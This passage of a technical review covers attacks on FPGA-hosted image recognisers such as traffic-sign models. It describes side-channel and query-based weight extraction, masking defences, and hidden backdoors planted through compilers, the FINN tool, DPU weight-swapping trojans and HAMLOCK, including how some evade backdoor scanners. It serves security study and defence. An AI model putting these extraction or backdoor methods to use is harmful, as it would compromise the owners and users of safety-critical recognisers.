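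The same limitation applies to *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025). The team built eight FINN versions of a five-layer network for reading handwritten digits, with four degrees of folding and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. After training on 5,120 traces, their attack identified the settings with over 95% accuracy in 337 milliseconds. When it averaged four traces, it identified them all correctly in 421 milliseconds. The conditions were fairly realistic, because the chip's processor was running Linux and the attacker didn't know the input images. Knowing the number of bits helps a thief because it determines how many values they have to try for each weight.

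An inspector could use the same leakage to check which model an FPGA is running. Meyers also developed a way to identify the network from the FPGA's power pattern, without seeing the network's outputs, and reports 100% accuracy across several architectures, boards and temperatures. The inspector would need reference measurements of the approved model and a sensor that the owner can't tamper with.

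### Recovering the images

Early remote attacks on FPGAs targeted the input rather than the model. Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, put a voltage sensor on the same chip as a network with one-bit weights and reconstructed the handwritten digits it was processing. They monitored the first layer, where power use differs between the image's background and the pen strokes. The best match between original and reconstruction (normalised cross-correlation) was 79% on laboratory boards and 72% on FPGAs rented from Amazon. The attack assumes that the network processes the same image many times, as may happen with video from a fixed camera.

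The attack also requires the attacker's circuit to be on the victim's chip. Moini and colleagues described sharing one FPGA among several customers as a proposal that researchers were exploring. They also pointed out a more ordinary route, in which a purchased circuit block contains a hidden sensor. This could affect a roadside recogniser even if no other customer uses its chip.

Meyers and his co-authors later trained a neural network to reconstruct images directly from power traces. The original recogniser correctly classified 96.4% of the reconstructed digits, compared with 98.7% of the real ones. The figure fell to 65% for pictures of clothing (88% for the originals), and to 55% for digits on a larger FPGA board. The attack still worked when the victim's weights differed from those used in training, so a thief could prepare it on their own network.

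Image reconstruction is a threat to the owner of a face recogniser, but the owner of a traffic-sign recogniser has little to fear from it because a picture of a stop sign isn't secret. Meyers reports that training a network to leak less cut the success of reconstruction by about 66%.

### Recovering the weights

Attacks on weights have been less successful. The one whose target is closest to an FPGA sign recogniser is in *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019), where the team built a digit recogniser with one-bit weights and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The circuit adds a neuron's inputs in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs. A register in the second stage therefore depends on four pixels, each with a plus or minus sign set by its weight, so an attacker has 16 combinations of signs to test.

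The correct combination stood out from the others, and so did its exact opposite, as Dubey and colleagues had expected. They report success with only 200 traces in their abstract, but the attack they describe step by step needed about 40,000 to reach 99.99% confidence. They argue that an attacker could find the remaining weights from the same measurements. That would mean repeating the test for about 200,000 groups of four weights in the first layer alone.

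Later attacks show that weights are difficult to read from hardware that does many calculations at once. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, cite a successful attack on an FPGA accelerator with a three-by-three grid of multipliers. They also cite an attack on a much more parallel accelerator, where the attackers could recover weights only from filters with a single input and output channel.

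Brosch and colleagues then studied the effect systematically, using 8-bit weights. In their design, each processing unit computes one neuron, and all units receive the same input at the same time. The attacker targets one unit, so the power used by the others is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the target's power divided by the variance of the others' combined power. If the units varied independently, the ratio for *n* units would be 1/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for two units and about 0.07 for 16. In their simulations, which included no other noise, the ratio was close to zero beyond 16 units.

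Correlation power analysis can work with a weak signal if the attacker has enough traces. But according to Brosch and colleagues, current research suggests that an attacker can't effectively read the weights of a highly parallel accelerator from the power use of the whole chip. The attacker would need to place a fine radio probe over the right part of the chip, and may have to remove the package first.

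### Why a key is easier to steal than a network

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked whether correlation power analysis could recover a complete trained network. They pointed out that earlier work had mostly recovered a few weights from the first layers, often in networks with random weights. They knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a device in the field.

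The simulated attacker had ideal conditions. For every weight, the attacker received the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the running sum, with no noise or interference from neighbouring calculations. The attacker also knew the architecture. The target networks classified small colour photographs into ten classes, using 16-bit floating-point numbers.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
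|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | One step of the cipher | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of layers matters more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but the attack on it failed at the second-to-last layer even with 200,000 traces. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The calculations for the ResNet-18 attempt took about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor, and renting one for that long would cost over $5,000.

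Deep layers are hard to attack because correlation power analysis needs varied inputs, and an image-recognition network gradually reduces that variation from layer to layer. By the last layers, many different photographs of a dog produce similar numbers. Showing the network random coloured dots doesn't help a thief, because they produced even less variation in the deep layers than real photographs did. For the larger networks, Qaiss and colleagues also had to choose, for each weight, the part of the image where its inputs varied most.

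Floating-point rounding is a separate obstacle to recovering exact weights. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant digits, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Just above 8, the next available number is 8.0078125. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.1 gives a sum of 8.1015625 after rounding, and so do about 128 neighbouring values of the weight, so an attacker can't distinguish them by measuring that sum. Other inputs distinguish some of these weights, but near the end of a long sum almost every input gives the same result for neighbouring weights. Even 150,000 noise-free traces weren't enough to recover all the exact weights of the eight-layer network.

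However, a thief rarely needs exact weights. With 5,000 traces, the copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, even though some of its weights were wrong. Rounding hides many small errors in the copy, just as it hides small differences from the attacker. Another common step replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes any error in them. The copy was also nearly as good as the original for designing images that fool the original. A thief could therefore use an approximate copy of a sign recogniser to work out which sticker would make the original misread a stop sign.

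In certain layers, the attack couldn't tell a set of weights from the same set with all the signs flipped, and this error made the copy keep getting one class wrong. A few labelled photographs were enough to find and correct it. A thief who gets only the first layers can still keep those and train the rest, which takes much less training data than starting from nothing.

Making a working copy of the eight-layer network took more traces as noise increased. With low noise, meaning random errors of about four bits in each measurement, it took around 200,000. At eight bits it took around 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 weren't enough.

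To find a realistic error level, Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulation to BarraCUDA, an earlier attack that measured radio emissions from a small graphics processor. The best fit was an error of about 850 bits, while the true signal in a 16-bit register is at most 16 bits. They then attacked a trained network at this error level, using 12.24 million traces. The attack recovered exactly 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights and 1.74% of the second layer's. In the original BarraCUDA setting, which used random weights and corrected the attacker's mistakes as the attack went on, the same number of traces recovered about 86% and 76%. They conclude that extracting even the first layer takes more than ten million traces under realistic conditions, and that full extraction remains an open problem.

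### How much of this applies to an FPGA

These results are less reassuring for the owner of an FPGA recogniser than for the owner of a large model on a graphics processor. FPGA recognisers often use small whole numbers, and adding whole numbers in a wide enough register involves no rounding, so two different weights give different sums whenever the input isn't zero. There are also fewer candidate values for each weight. An 8-bit weight has 256 and a one-bit weight has two, while the 16-bit floating-point numbers between −5 and 5 include about 35,000 values. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that networks with whole-number arithmetic may be easier to attack, and leave this for future work.

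Many FPGA recognisers are also shallow. The example network with 25,450 parameters has only two layers of weights, and in the simulations the weights in the first layers were by far the easiest to read.

The noise level might also be very different, since it came from a graphics processor and nobody has shown that it holds for FPGAs. Dubey and colleagues needed tens of thousands of traces on a real FPGA, not millions. However, they used a board made for such measurements, and an ordinary product would probably give a weaker signal. A thief who owns the device can also collect traces quickly. The slower of the two traffic-sign circuits described earlier handles 449 images a second, so 40,000 traces would take about a minute and a half. Even 12.24 million would take less than eight hours if the oscilloscope could record them at that rate.

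Parallel hardware makes the weights harder to read. The simulations gave the attacker a separate, clean measurement for each weight, whereas an FPGA may process hundreds of weights in the same clock cycle. A design that reuses a few multipliers to save money is therefore easier to read than one that does all the multiplications at once. Building the weights into the wiring helps if it makes the circuit more parallel, but it doesn't remove the leak, because the registers still hold sums that depend on the weights.

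A skilled attacker could probably make at least an approximate copy of a small recogniser with whole-number weights and few multipliers. Copying a deep, highly parallel one would probably require a fine radio probe and a lot of time. Both judgements are partly extrapolation, since no published attack has copied a complete trained recogniser from an FPGA by measuring its power use or radio emission.

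The bitstream key is often a better target than the weights because it is short, AES scrambles its data thoroughly, and one key decrypts the whole model. Signature checks limit which files a thief can use to attack the key, but there is no equivalent check on the inputs used to attack the weights, because an image recogniser has to accept whatever images the camera sends it.

### Masking and what it costs

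Masking is the main defence that researchers have tested on FPGA recognisers. It splits every secret bit into two random-looking parts, called shares, so that the power used to process either one is unrelated to the secret. Masking doesn't reduce the chip's overall power use or make it constant.

To mask a bit *a*, the chip draws a random bit a₀ and calculates a₁ = a ⊕ a₀. These two shares differ if *a* is 1 and match if *a* is 0, but each share by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chip draws new random bits for every run and never combines the shares during the calculation.

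XOR is easy to mask, because the circuit can process each set of shares separately. AND is harder. The result of *a* AND *b* depends on all four combinations of shares:

a · b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

Adding the four products directly would put the secret result on a wire, so the circuit starts with a fresh random bit *r* and adds the products to it one at a time. The final sum is one share of the result, and *r* is the other. If the first two products combine before *r* arrives, the wire briefly carries a₀ · (b₀ ⊕ b₁), which equals a₀ · b and so leaks *b*. Registers between the steps prevent this by making the signals arrive in the right order.

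Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, used such gates to mask an entire digit recogniser with one-bit weights. Their earlier design, MaskedNet, masked only part of the calculation, at two to three times the latency and area, and they report that it leaked after 40,000 traces. BoMaNet breaks every addition into XOR and AND operations. A masked 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles, so the circuit works on 101 neurons in turn to avoid waiting for each result.

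The masked recogniser was only about 3.5% slower than the unprotected one but took 5.9 times the area. The number of lookup tables rose from 1,833 to 9,833, about twice what the smallest Spartan UltraScale+ has. Two-thirds of the increase came from the logic that keeps track of 101 sums at once. The slowdown was small partly because the unprotected design was already slow. It had a single adder and took roughly a tenth of a second per image, which may be too slow for a moving car. A faster design with hundreds of adders would need to mask each one.

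To test the masking, Dubey and colleagues compared the power traces for one fixed image with those for random images. A clear difference between the averages would mean a leak. With the random-number generator switched off, the circuit failed the test throughout. With it on, they found no leakage of the weights in 2 million traces, which took a week to record. The only differences appeared while the circuit was loading the pixels, which they didn't treat as secret.

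This test checks one moment at a time. Masking with two shares doesn't prevent a second-order attack, which combines measurements of both shares. Dubey and colleagues found no second-order leak in the full circuit with a million traces, but they found one in its basic AND gate, using 32 copies of the gate and 500,000 traces. More shares would make an attack harder still but would also take up more chip area. Masking also doesn't stop an attacker who freezes the chip, as Chypnosis showed.

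Defences with less overhead protect less. Luo and colleagues rearranged the order of calculations and added pauses so that one kind of layer resembles another. They report that this doubles the effort of working out the architecture and slows the network by 3.06%, but it doesn't hide the weights. Even full masking doesn't stop a thief from training a copy on the model's answers.

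## Copying the model through its answers

A recogniser must accept images and give answers to be useful, so anyone who can use it can collect pairs of the two, and every pair reveals something about the weights. Encryption, signature checks and masking can't prevent this, because the chip is working as its owner intended. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that cryptographic methods for using a model without seeing it have the same limitation, since they hide the calculation but not what its results reveal.

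### Two kinds of copy

Some attackers only want a copy that agrees with the original on most ordinary images. Others want the weights themselves, which is much harder.

Even a perfect attack can't recover every weight from the answers, because some changes to the weights, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections, never affect an answer. Exact recovery therefore means finding weights that differ from the original's only by such changes. The resulting copy answers every possible input as the original would, including inputs designed to fool the original. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker may also be able to use a face recogniser's weights to reconstruct pictures of people in the training data.

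### How a change of slope reveals the weights

Most research on exact recovery concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so equal steps in a pixel's brightness produce equal steps in the output. The slope changes only at inputs where a unit switches, which Carlini and colleagues call critical points.

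Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

The attacker knows none of these numbers but has found that the slope changes at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, where the first unit's sum is 0. They measure the slope on either side of this point by slightly changing one input at a time.

| Point | Slope as x₁ increases | Slope as x₂ increases |
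|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 1), first unit off | 1 | 1 |
| (3.1, 1), first unit on | 7 | −11 |
| Difference | 6 | −12 |

The second unit is on at both points, so its contribution cancels out. The differences, 6 and −12, are the first unit's weights, 2 and −4, multiplied by its output weight, 3. The attacker can't separate out the 3, but dividing −12 by 6 shows that the second weight is −2 times the first, so they write the weights as 1 and −2. The sum has to be 0 at the critical point, which makes the constant −1. The true values, 2, −4 and −2, are twice these, so the copy gives the same answers if the attacker uses an output weight of 6 instead of 3.

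The attacker still has to find the correct sign. A unit with weights −1 and 2 and a constant of 1 switches at the same inputs but is on where the real one is off. To tell them apart, the attacker works out the second unit's weights in the same way, then moves away from the critical point in a direction that doesn't change that unit's sum. Raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 increases the output from 9 to 27, while the opposite step leaves it at 9. The unit is therefore on in the first direction, so 1 and −2 have the right signs.

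To find critical points, the attacker picks a random line segment in the input space and compares the slope of the model's output at its two ends. If the slopes differ, a unit switches somewhere in between, and the attacker finds the point by repeatedly halving the interval. In a deeper network, some of these points belong to later layers. The attacker can tell them apart because repeated measurements give the same weights for a unit in the first layer but inconsistent weights for a unit in a later one. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer.

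Errors grow from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues report that an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. They added a step that refines each layer before the attack moves on.

### Recovery from raw scores

Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, which is almost the same size as the example network of 25,450 parameters. They needed about 600,000 queries, and no recovered weight was off by more than a billionth. For a network with 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters, they needed 3 million queries and less than an hour.

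The attack relied on generous assumptions: the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and saw the raw score, which the network calculated with 64-bit floating-point numbers. For deep networks, the time needed to work out the signs also grew exponentially with the number of units.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential-time step in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and applied their method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. However, *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that the approach behind these attacks couldn't recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. It describes improvements that recover weights from deeper layers, though floating-point rounding remained the main obstacle to a complete attack.

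Keeping the architecture secret may not help much. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered both the architecture and the weights of small convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights for all the other pixels are zero. If the non-zero weights fill a 5 × 5 square, the filter is 5 × 5. Extracting one of the networks took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.

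### Recovery from labels alone

Many recognisers output only a class label. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a label from *K* classes carries at most log₂ *K* bits of information. For 43 classes of traffic sign, that is about 5.4 bits, whereas 43 raw scores of 64 bits each could carry up to 2,752 bits.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can find the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image changes its label. They start with two images that get different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them, keeping the labels different. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and a bend usually occurs where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker measures which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. For a unit in the first layer, one bend narrows the direction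 of the unit's weights to a plane, and a second bend from the same unit normally determines it.

Chen and colleagues published the first such attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). Their attack took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters, but its running time grew exponentially with network size. Carlini and new co-authors avoided this exponential growth in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). They reported extracting nearly a million parameters from an image-recognition network with 832 hidden units.

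That result is weaker than it sounds. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out that in the tests on trained networks, Carlini's group worked out the signs with information from inside the network, which a real attacker wouldn't have. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito and colleagues found that a single unit that is almost always on can also block the attack. The attacker needs to see the unit switch, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They got around this by working out the unit's weights from later layers.

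In September 2026, Ito and colleagues demonstrated what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only output labels. The networks classified digits or clothing and had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never on. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so agreement on real pictures might differ.

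The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. Nearly all of them were used to measure bends in the boundary. Each bend took roughly 265,000 queries because the attacker has to measure the boundary's direction pixel by pixel on both sides of the bend.

Larger image-recognition models are difficult to copy even with access to some of their internals. Biswas and colleagues tried to copy two photo-recognition models using internal values and some of the true weights, but the copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images.

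### Why coarse arithmetic gets in the way

In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) measured how much exact recovery depends on precise arithmetic. They attacked networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units, using raw scores. With 64-bit numbers, they recovered the weights almost exactly. With 32-bit numbers, the typical error of their simplest method on trained networks rose from about one ten-billionth to about one thousandth. With 16-bit numbers, only 1.1% of the switches they tried to measure in trained networks were usable, and most of the resulting weights were far off.

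For example, the two-input network outputs 8.9 at (2.9, 1) and 9.7 at (3.1, 1). If it rounded its output to the nearest 10, both would become 10, and tiny changes to the inputs would have no visible effect. Larger changes would alter the output, but in a network with many units they would also cross other critical points.

Rounding only the final score is a weaker defence. Abad and colleagues cite a 2026 MIT course project that recovered slopes from rounded scores by taking longer steps within a region where no unit switches. The project's network did its internal calculations at full precision.

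FPGA recognisers often use low-precision numbers throughout. The one-bit traffic-sign network described earlier passes only −1 or +1 between its binary layers, so those values jump and have no slope to measure. In an 8-bit network, values change in steps rather than along a smooth slope. Qaiss and colleagues consider these query attacks inapplicable even to their own 16-bit image networks, though other researchers have begun to combine queries with radio measurements. Recovering the exact weights of an 8-bit or one-bit recogniser would probably take a different method, which may be possible because each weight has so few possible values.

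### Training a substitute

Coarse arithmetic doesn't stop an attacker who only needs a copy that usually gives the same answers as the original. The attacker sends the chip a large set of images, records the labels it returns, and trains their own network on the results.

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) copied 8-bit image recognisers designed for small commercial microcontroller boards, using only the recognisers' answers to chosen images. A second microcontroller imitated the camera, sent images to the board and read the answers from an output pin. They used 50,000 images and started from public networks already trained on ordinary photographs, so they didn't need to know the target's architecture.

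| Target | Target's accuracy | Copies' accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | 84.3% | 83.0–84.4% | 82.7–83.8% |
| Person or no person | 85.6% | 69.6–72.0% | 79.4–82.1% |

The agreement on photographs is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Two unrelated networks that are each right 84% of the time would agree on about 71% of images if their mistakes were independent, and on more if they tended to misclassify the same images. Huckelberry and colleagues also used images from the target's own training set, which a thief may not have.

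The copies were still good enough to help attack the originals. The researchers used them to find changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which are hard for people to notice. These changes reduced the photo recogniser's accuracy from 85.3% to 38%. The person detector's accuracy fell less, from 86.1% to 73.4%.

Copies of the 8-bit recognisers agreed with their targets about as often as copies of the 32-bit versions did. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) similarly argues that quantisation adds noise to language models on small devices but shouldn't count as a defence against this kind of copying.

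The faster of the two traffic-sign circuits described earlier could label all the training photographs in the German benchmark in just over a minute. Since those photographs already come with correct labels, an attacker would query the chip mainly to learn its particular mistakes and use them to fool it.

### What the hardware can limit

Returning only a label makes exact recovery of the model much harder. It does little to stop an attacker from training a substitute, since Huckelberry and colleagues did so using only labels. The owner also loses confidence scores, which a car might use to ignore doubtful readings.

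The chip can also limit how many images it accepts per second. The camera in Huckelberry's experiments delivered at most 30, while the slower traffic-sign circuit handles 449 and the small example network about 90,000. At these speeds, the queries alone would take:

| Attack | Queries | At 30 a second | At 449 a second | At 90,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute training | 50,000 | 28 minutes | 2 minutes | Under a second |
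| Exact recovery from raw scores, 128 hidden units | 3 million | 28 hours | 2 hours | Half a minute |
| Exact recovery from labels, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years | 4.5 months | 16 hours |
| Exact recovery from labels, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 112 years | 7.5 years | 2 weeks |

A fast chip without a rate limit therefore loses much of the benefit of hiding its scores. A limit of 30 images a second would barely affect a roadside recogniser, whose camera may not deliver more. But an attacker who buys 100 identical units can divide the work among them, which would cut the time needed from 5.6 years to about three weeks.

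No practical limit on the query rate stops substitute training. For 50,000 queries to take a year, the chip could answer only one query every ten and a half minutes. On the slowest board that Huckelberry and colleagues tested, the queries took 3.4 hours simply because the processor was slow.

An owner could also make the chip accept images only from its own camera, for example by having the camera sign each picture with a key. This would block the imitation camera, so the attacker would have to show pictures to the real one on a screen. Exact recovery would then probably be impossible, because it needs very fine control of the inputs, and a camera adds noise and rounds the brightness of each pixel. The attacker could still train a substitute model, which doesn't need such precision, using an ordinary screen that shows 30 pictures a second. The owner would also have to protect another key,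 inside the camera, and pair a new camera with the chip whenever the old one broke.

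## Tampering that the lock does not catch

A signature check confirms that a file is the one its owner signed. It can't detect a change made before signing, a malicious circuit in the chip itself, or a disturbance after the circuit has loaded. In each case the chip starts normally, but the model gives wrong answers.

Many of these attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden function that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The simplest way to plant one is to add pictures of stop signs with the sticker to the training data and label them as another sign. The model still works on signs without the sticker, so its test accuracy hardly changes.

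### Models that change after testing

An owner who tests a model before building the bitstream may catch an ordinary backdoor, but not one that appears only after later processing. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) made models whose trigger had no effect until a standard, unmodified compiler translated the models for a processor or graphics chip.

Compilers reorder additions to save time, which can change how floating-point results are rounded. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. In ordinary models the differences were below one millionth. Chen and colleagues built their models to amplify such differences when the trigger was present. The trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and on 100% of images afterwards. Four backdoor detectors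 failed to flag the uncompiled models.

They also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found an input pattern that made the compiled model's output differ from the original's, although nobody had planted it.

This attack probably wouldn't work on most FPGA recognisers, because they add whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which the backdoor appears when someone quantises the model, and nearly every FPGA recogniser is quantised. An owner should therefore test the quantised model as well as the original.

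### A trojan added by the design software

*ImpNet* (2022) described a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor without changing the model's weights. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, tampered with the FPGA tool FINN in a similar way. They assume the attacker is a rogue employee or an intruder who can modify the tool but never sees the owner's model or data.

A trojaned version of FINN adds a small circuit to the last layer, where the network calculates a score for each class. The circuit counts images and, from the fifth one onward, adds 255 to the score for class 3, so the network always chooses class 3. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs. Other versions act only on every fifth image or swap the scores of two classes, and the mildest reduced accuracy by 0.90%. The trojan increased the number of lookup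 tables by at most 6.71%, and the speed stayed about the same.

FINN's built-in check compares the circuit with the original model, but it uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reaches five. Testing a few dozen images on the finished board would expose the most drastic version, but an attacker could avoid that by choosing a larger number. At 30 images a second, a 30-bit counter would take over 13 months to fill, though it would presumably restart whenever the device lost power.

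### Thirty altered weights in a commercial accelerator

Larger recognisers often run on a general-purpose accelerator that reads the weights from external memory, and many owners use a ready-made accelerator design. In *Evil from Within* (ACSAC security conference, 2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues hid a trojan in one such design, Xilinx's DPU. They ran the altered design on a Zynq UltraScale+ board with a network trained on German traffic signs.

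The trojan is in the part of the accelerator that loads the weights. It compares the memory address of each load with a stored list. When an address matches, it replaces some of the incoming weights with its own before the calculation starts. The weights in external memory never change, so a signature check on them still passes.

The trojan has room for only a few replacement weights. To find a small enough set, the researchers designed a trigger pattern that strongly excites one neuron just before the output layer. They then retrained only the output layer, with a penalty for every change. Thirty photographs of stop signs from their own city were enough, so they didn't need the owner's training data.

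Quantisation made it harder to keep the number of changed weights small. One form of the penalty produced a backdoor that changed only two weights, but made them very large. Eight-bit rounding divides the range from the smallest weight to the largest into 255 steps, so one extreme weight widens every step and alters nearly all the other rounded weights. The trojan would have had to replace 43,739 weights as a result. A gentler penalty produced slightly more changes, but smaller ones.

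With 30 weights replaced, the accelerator misclassified 78.15% of stop signs bearing the trigger as "right of way". The trigger covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as for the rounded model without a trojan. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no clock cycles. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, but this seems to be their share of the output layer alone, which has about 44,000 parameters, and their share of the whole network would be far smaller.

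This attack requires extensive access. Someone has to plant the circuit in the design, and someone has to obtain the model later and load the replacement weights. In the experiment, the researchers loaded the weights through a new bitstream, which a chip that enforces signatures would reject. A real attacker would need to include a hidden way to program the trojan. The researchers think that states and large corporations could carry out the attack.

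### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. The attack alters one to three neurons in the model so that they produce unusual values when the trigger is present. A small circuit in the chip detects those values, and a second circuit then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

In the one-neuron version, the neuron is in the first layer and responds only to the patch where the trigger goes. Suppose the patch has four pixels, the trigger sets them to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the neuron's weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1 with a constant of −1.5. The trigger gives a sum of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A plain grey patch with all pixels at 0.5 gives 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The circuit only has to read one bit, the sign of the sum, because the model recognises the trigger. Recognising it in hardware would take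 much more circuitry.

The three-neuron version spreads the altered neurons over randomly chosen layers, in case somebody inspects the first layer closely. The circuit acts only if all three values are high.

| Images | Triggered images misread, one neuron | Three neurons | Without the malicious chip | Accuracy lost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | Up to 0.4 points |
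| German traffic signs | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 0–0.2% | Up to 1.0 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 0.5–0.6% | Up to 1.8 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 0.1% | Up to 2.8 |

Testing the model alone does not reveal the backdoor, because the model labels triggered images correctly without the compromised chip. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small patch that makes a model assign many different images to the same class. No such patch exists here, because the link from the altered neurons to the wrong answer is in the chip. MNTD, which looks for statistical signs of tampering in a model, also found nothing, because so few neurons had changed. Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor either. It runs in uncompromised software, where triggered images are already labeled correctly, so there is no error that would cause training to change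 the altered neurons.

The scanners' failure to catch HAMLOCK is weaker evidence that the split makes a difference than it appears, because both also missed the ordinary backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (June 2026) reports that the same tools catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time. In the paper, that is true of only two detectors, which examine the network's internal behaviour as it processes each image. These two provide the best evidence that the split makes a difference, since they separated triggered from clean images well for the ordinary backdoor but no better than chance for HAMLOCK.

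The hardware half has had less testing. Amgain and colleagues designed the circuits for a custom chip and estimated their size with standard software. The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and up to 3.4% to its power use. The researchers argue that hardware tests would miss something so small, but they didn't run any. Their design also used 32-bit floating-point numbers, so an FPGA recogniser that uses whole numbers would need a slightly different detector, perhaps one that reads the top bits of a sum.

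On an FPGA, an attacker could add trojan circuits while generating the bitstream, and the owner would then sign the result. How often this happens is unknown. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) describes the evidence of trojans in deployed systems as limited, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widespread reports of such attacks on AI accelerators.

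### Faults from a neighbouring circuit

Even when the model and circuit are both correct, the model can still give wrong answers if someone disturbs it while it runs. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) showed how another tenant on the same FPGA can do this without touching the victim's files.

The attacker fills part of the chip with small loops that switch as fast as possible and draw a lot of current. Turning them on for 50 nanoseconds makes the supply voltage dip, which slows the signals on the chip. If weights are arriving from outside memory during the dip, the delay can make the accelerator read one weight twice and miss the next. For example, if the memory sends 12, −7, 30 and 5, the accelerator may receive 12, −7, −7 and 5. The attempt succeeded 84.84% of the time, or 58.91% with a type of loop that passes the design checks used by cloud companies.

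Random faults in the weights do little damage. A hundred of them reduced one network's accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%. The researchers therefore used an evolutionary search, which tries different moments for the faults, keeps those that increase errors most, and produces new candidates from them. The attacker needs only some test images and the network's outputs for them. Using this search, 26 faults made a ResNet-50 network on the FPGA misclassify every picture of an ostrich and reduced its overall accuracy from 73% to 47%. When the attacker knew the weights, a single fault reduced the accuracy of the compact MobileNetV2 network from 70.79% to 0.19%.

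Keeping the most sensitive layers on the chip roughly doubled the number of faults the attack needed. Sending the weights in a new random order each time worked better, and the victim model's accuracy was still 53.3% after 180 faults. But Rakin and colleagues cite a study in which such shuffling used up to nine times the energy. They consider the attack extremely difficult to detect from the chip's power use, because a neural network itself causes equally large voltage dips.

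A chip with a single tenant avoids the attack because no stranger's circuit shares its power supply. A small recogniser that keeps all its weights on the chip also has no transfer from outside memory to disturb. For the owner of a roadside device, the bigger concerns are a bought-in circuit block that contains the same power-hungry loops, or a thief who manipulates the supply voltage directly.

### Road signs that fool an unaltered model

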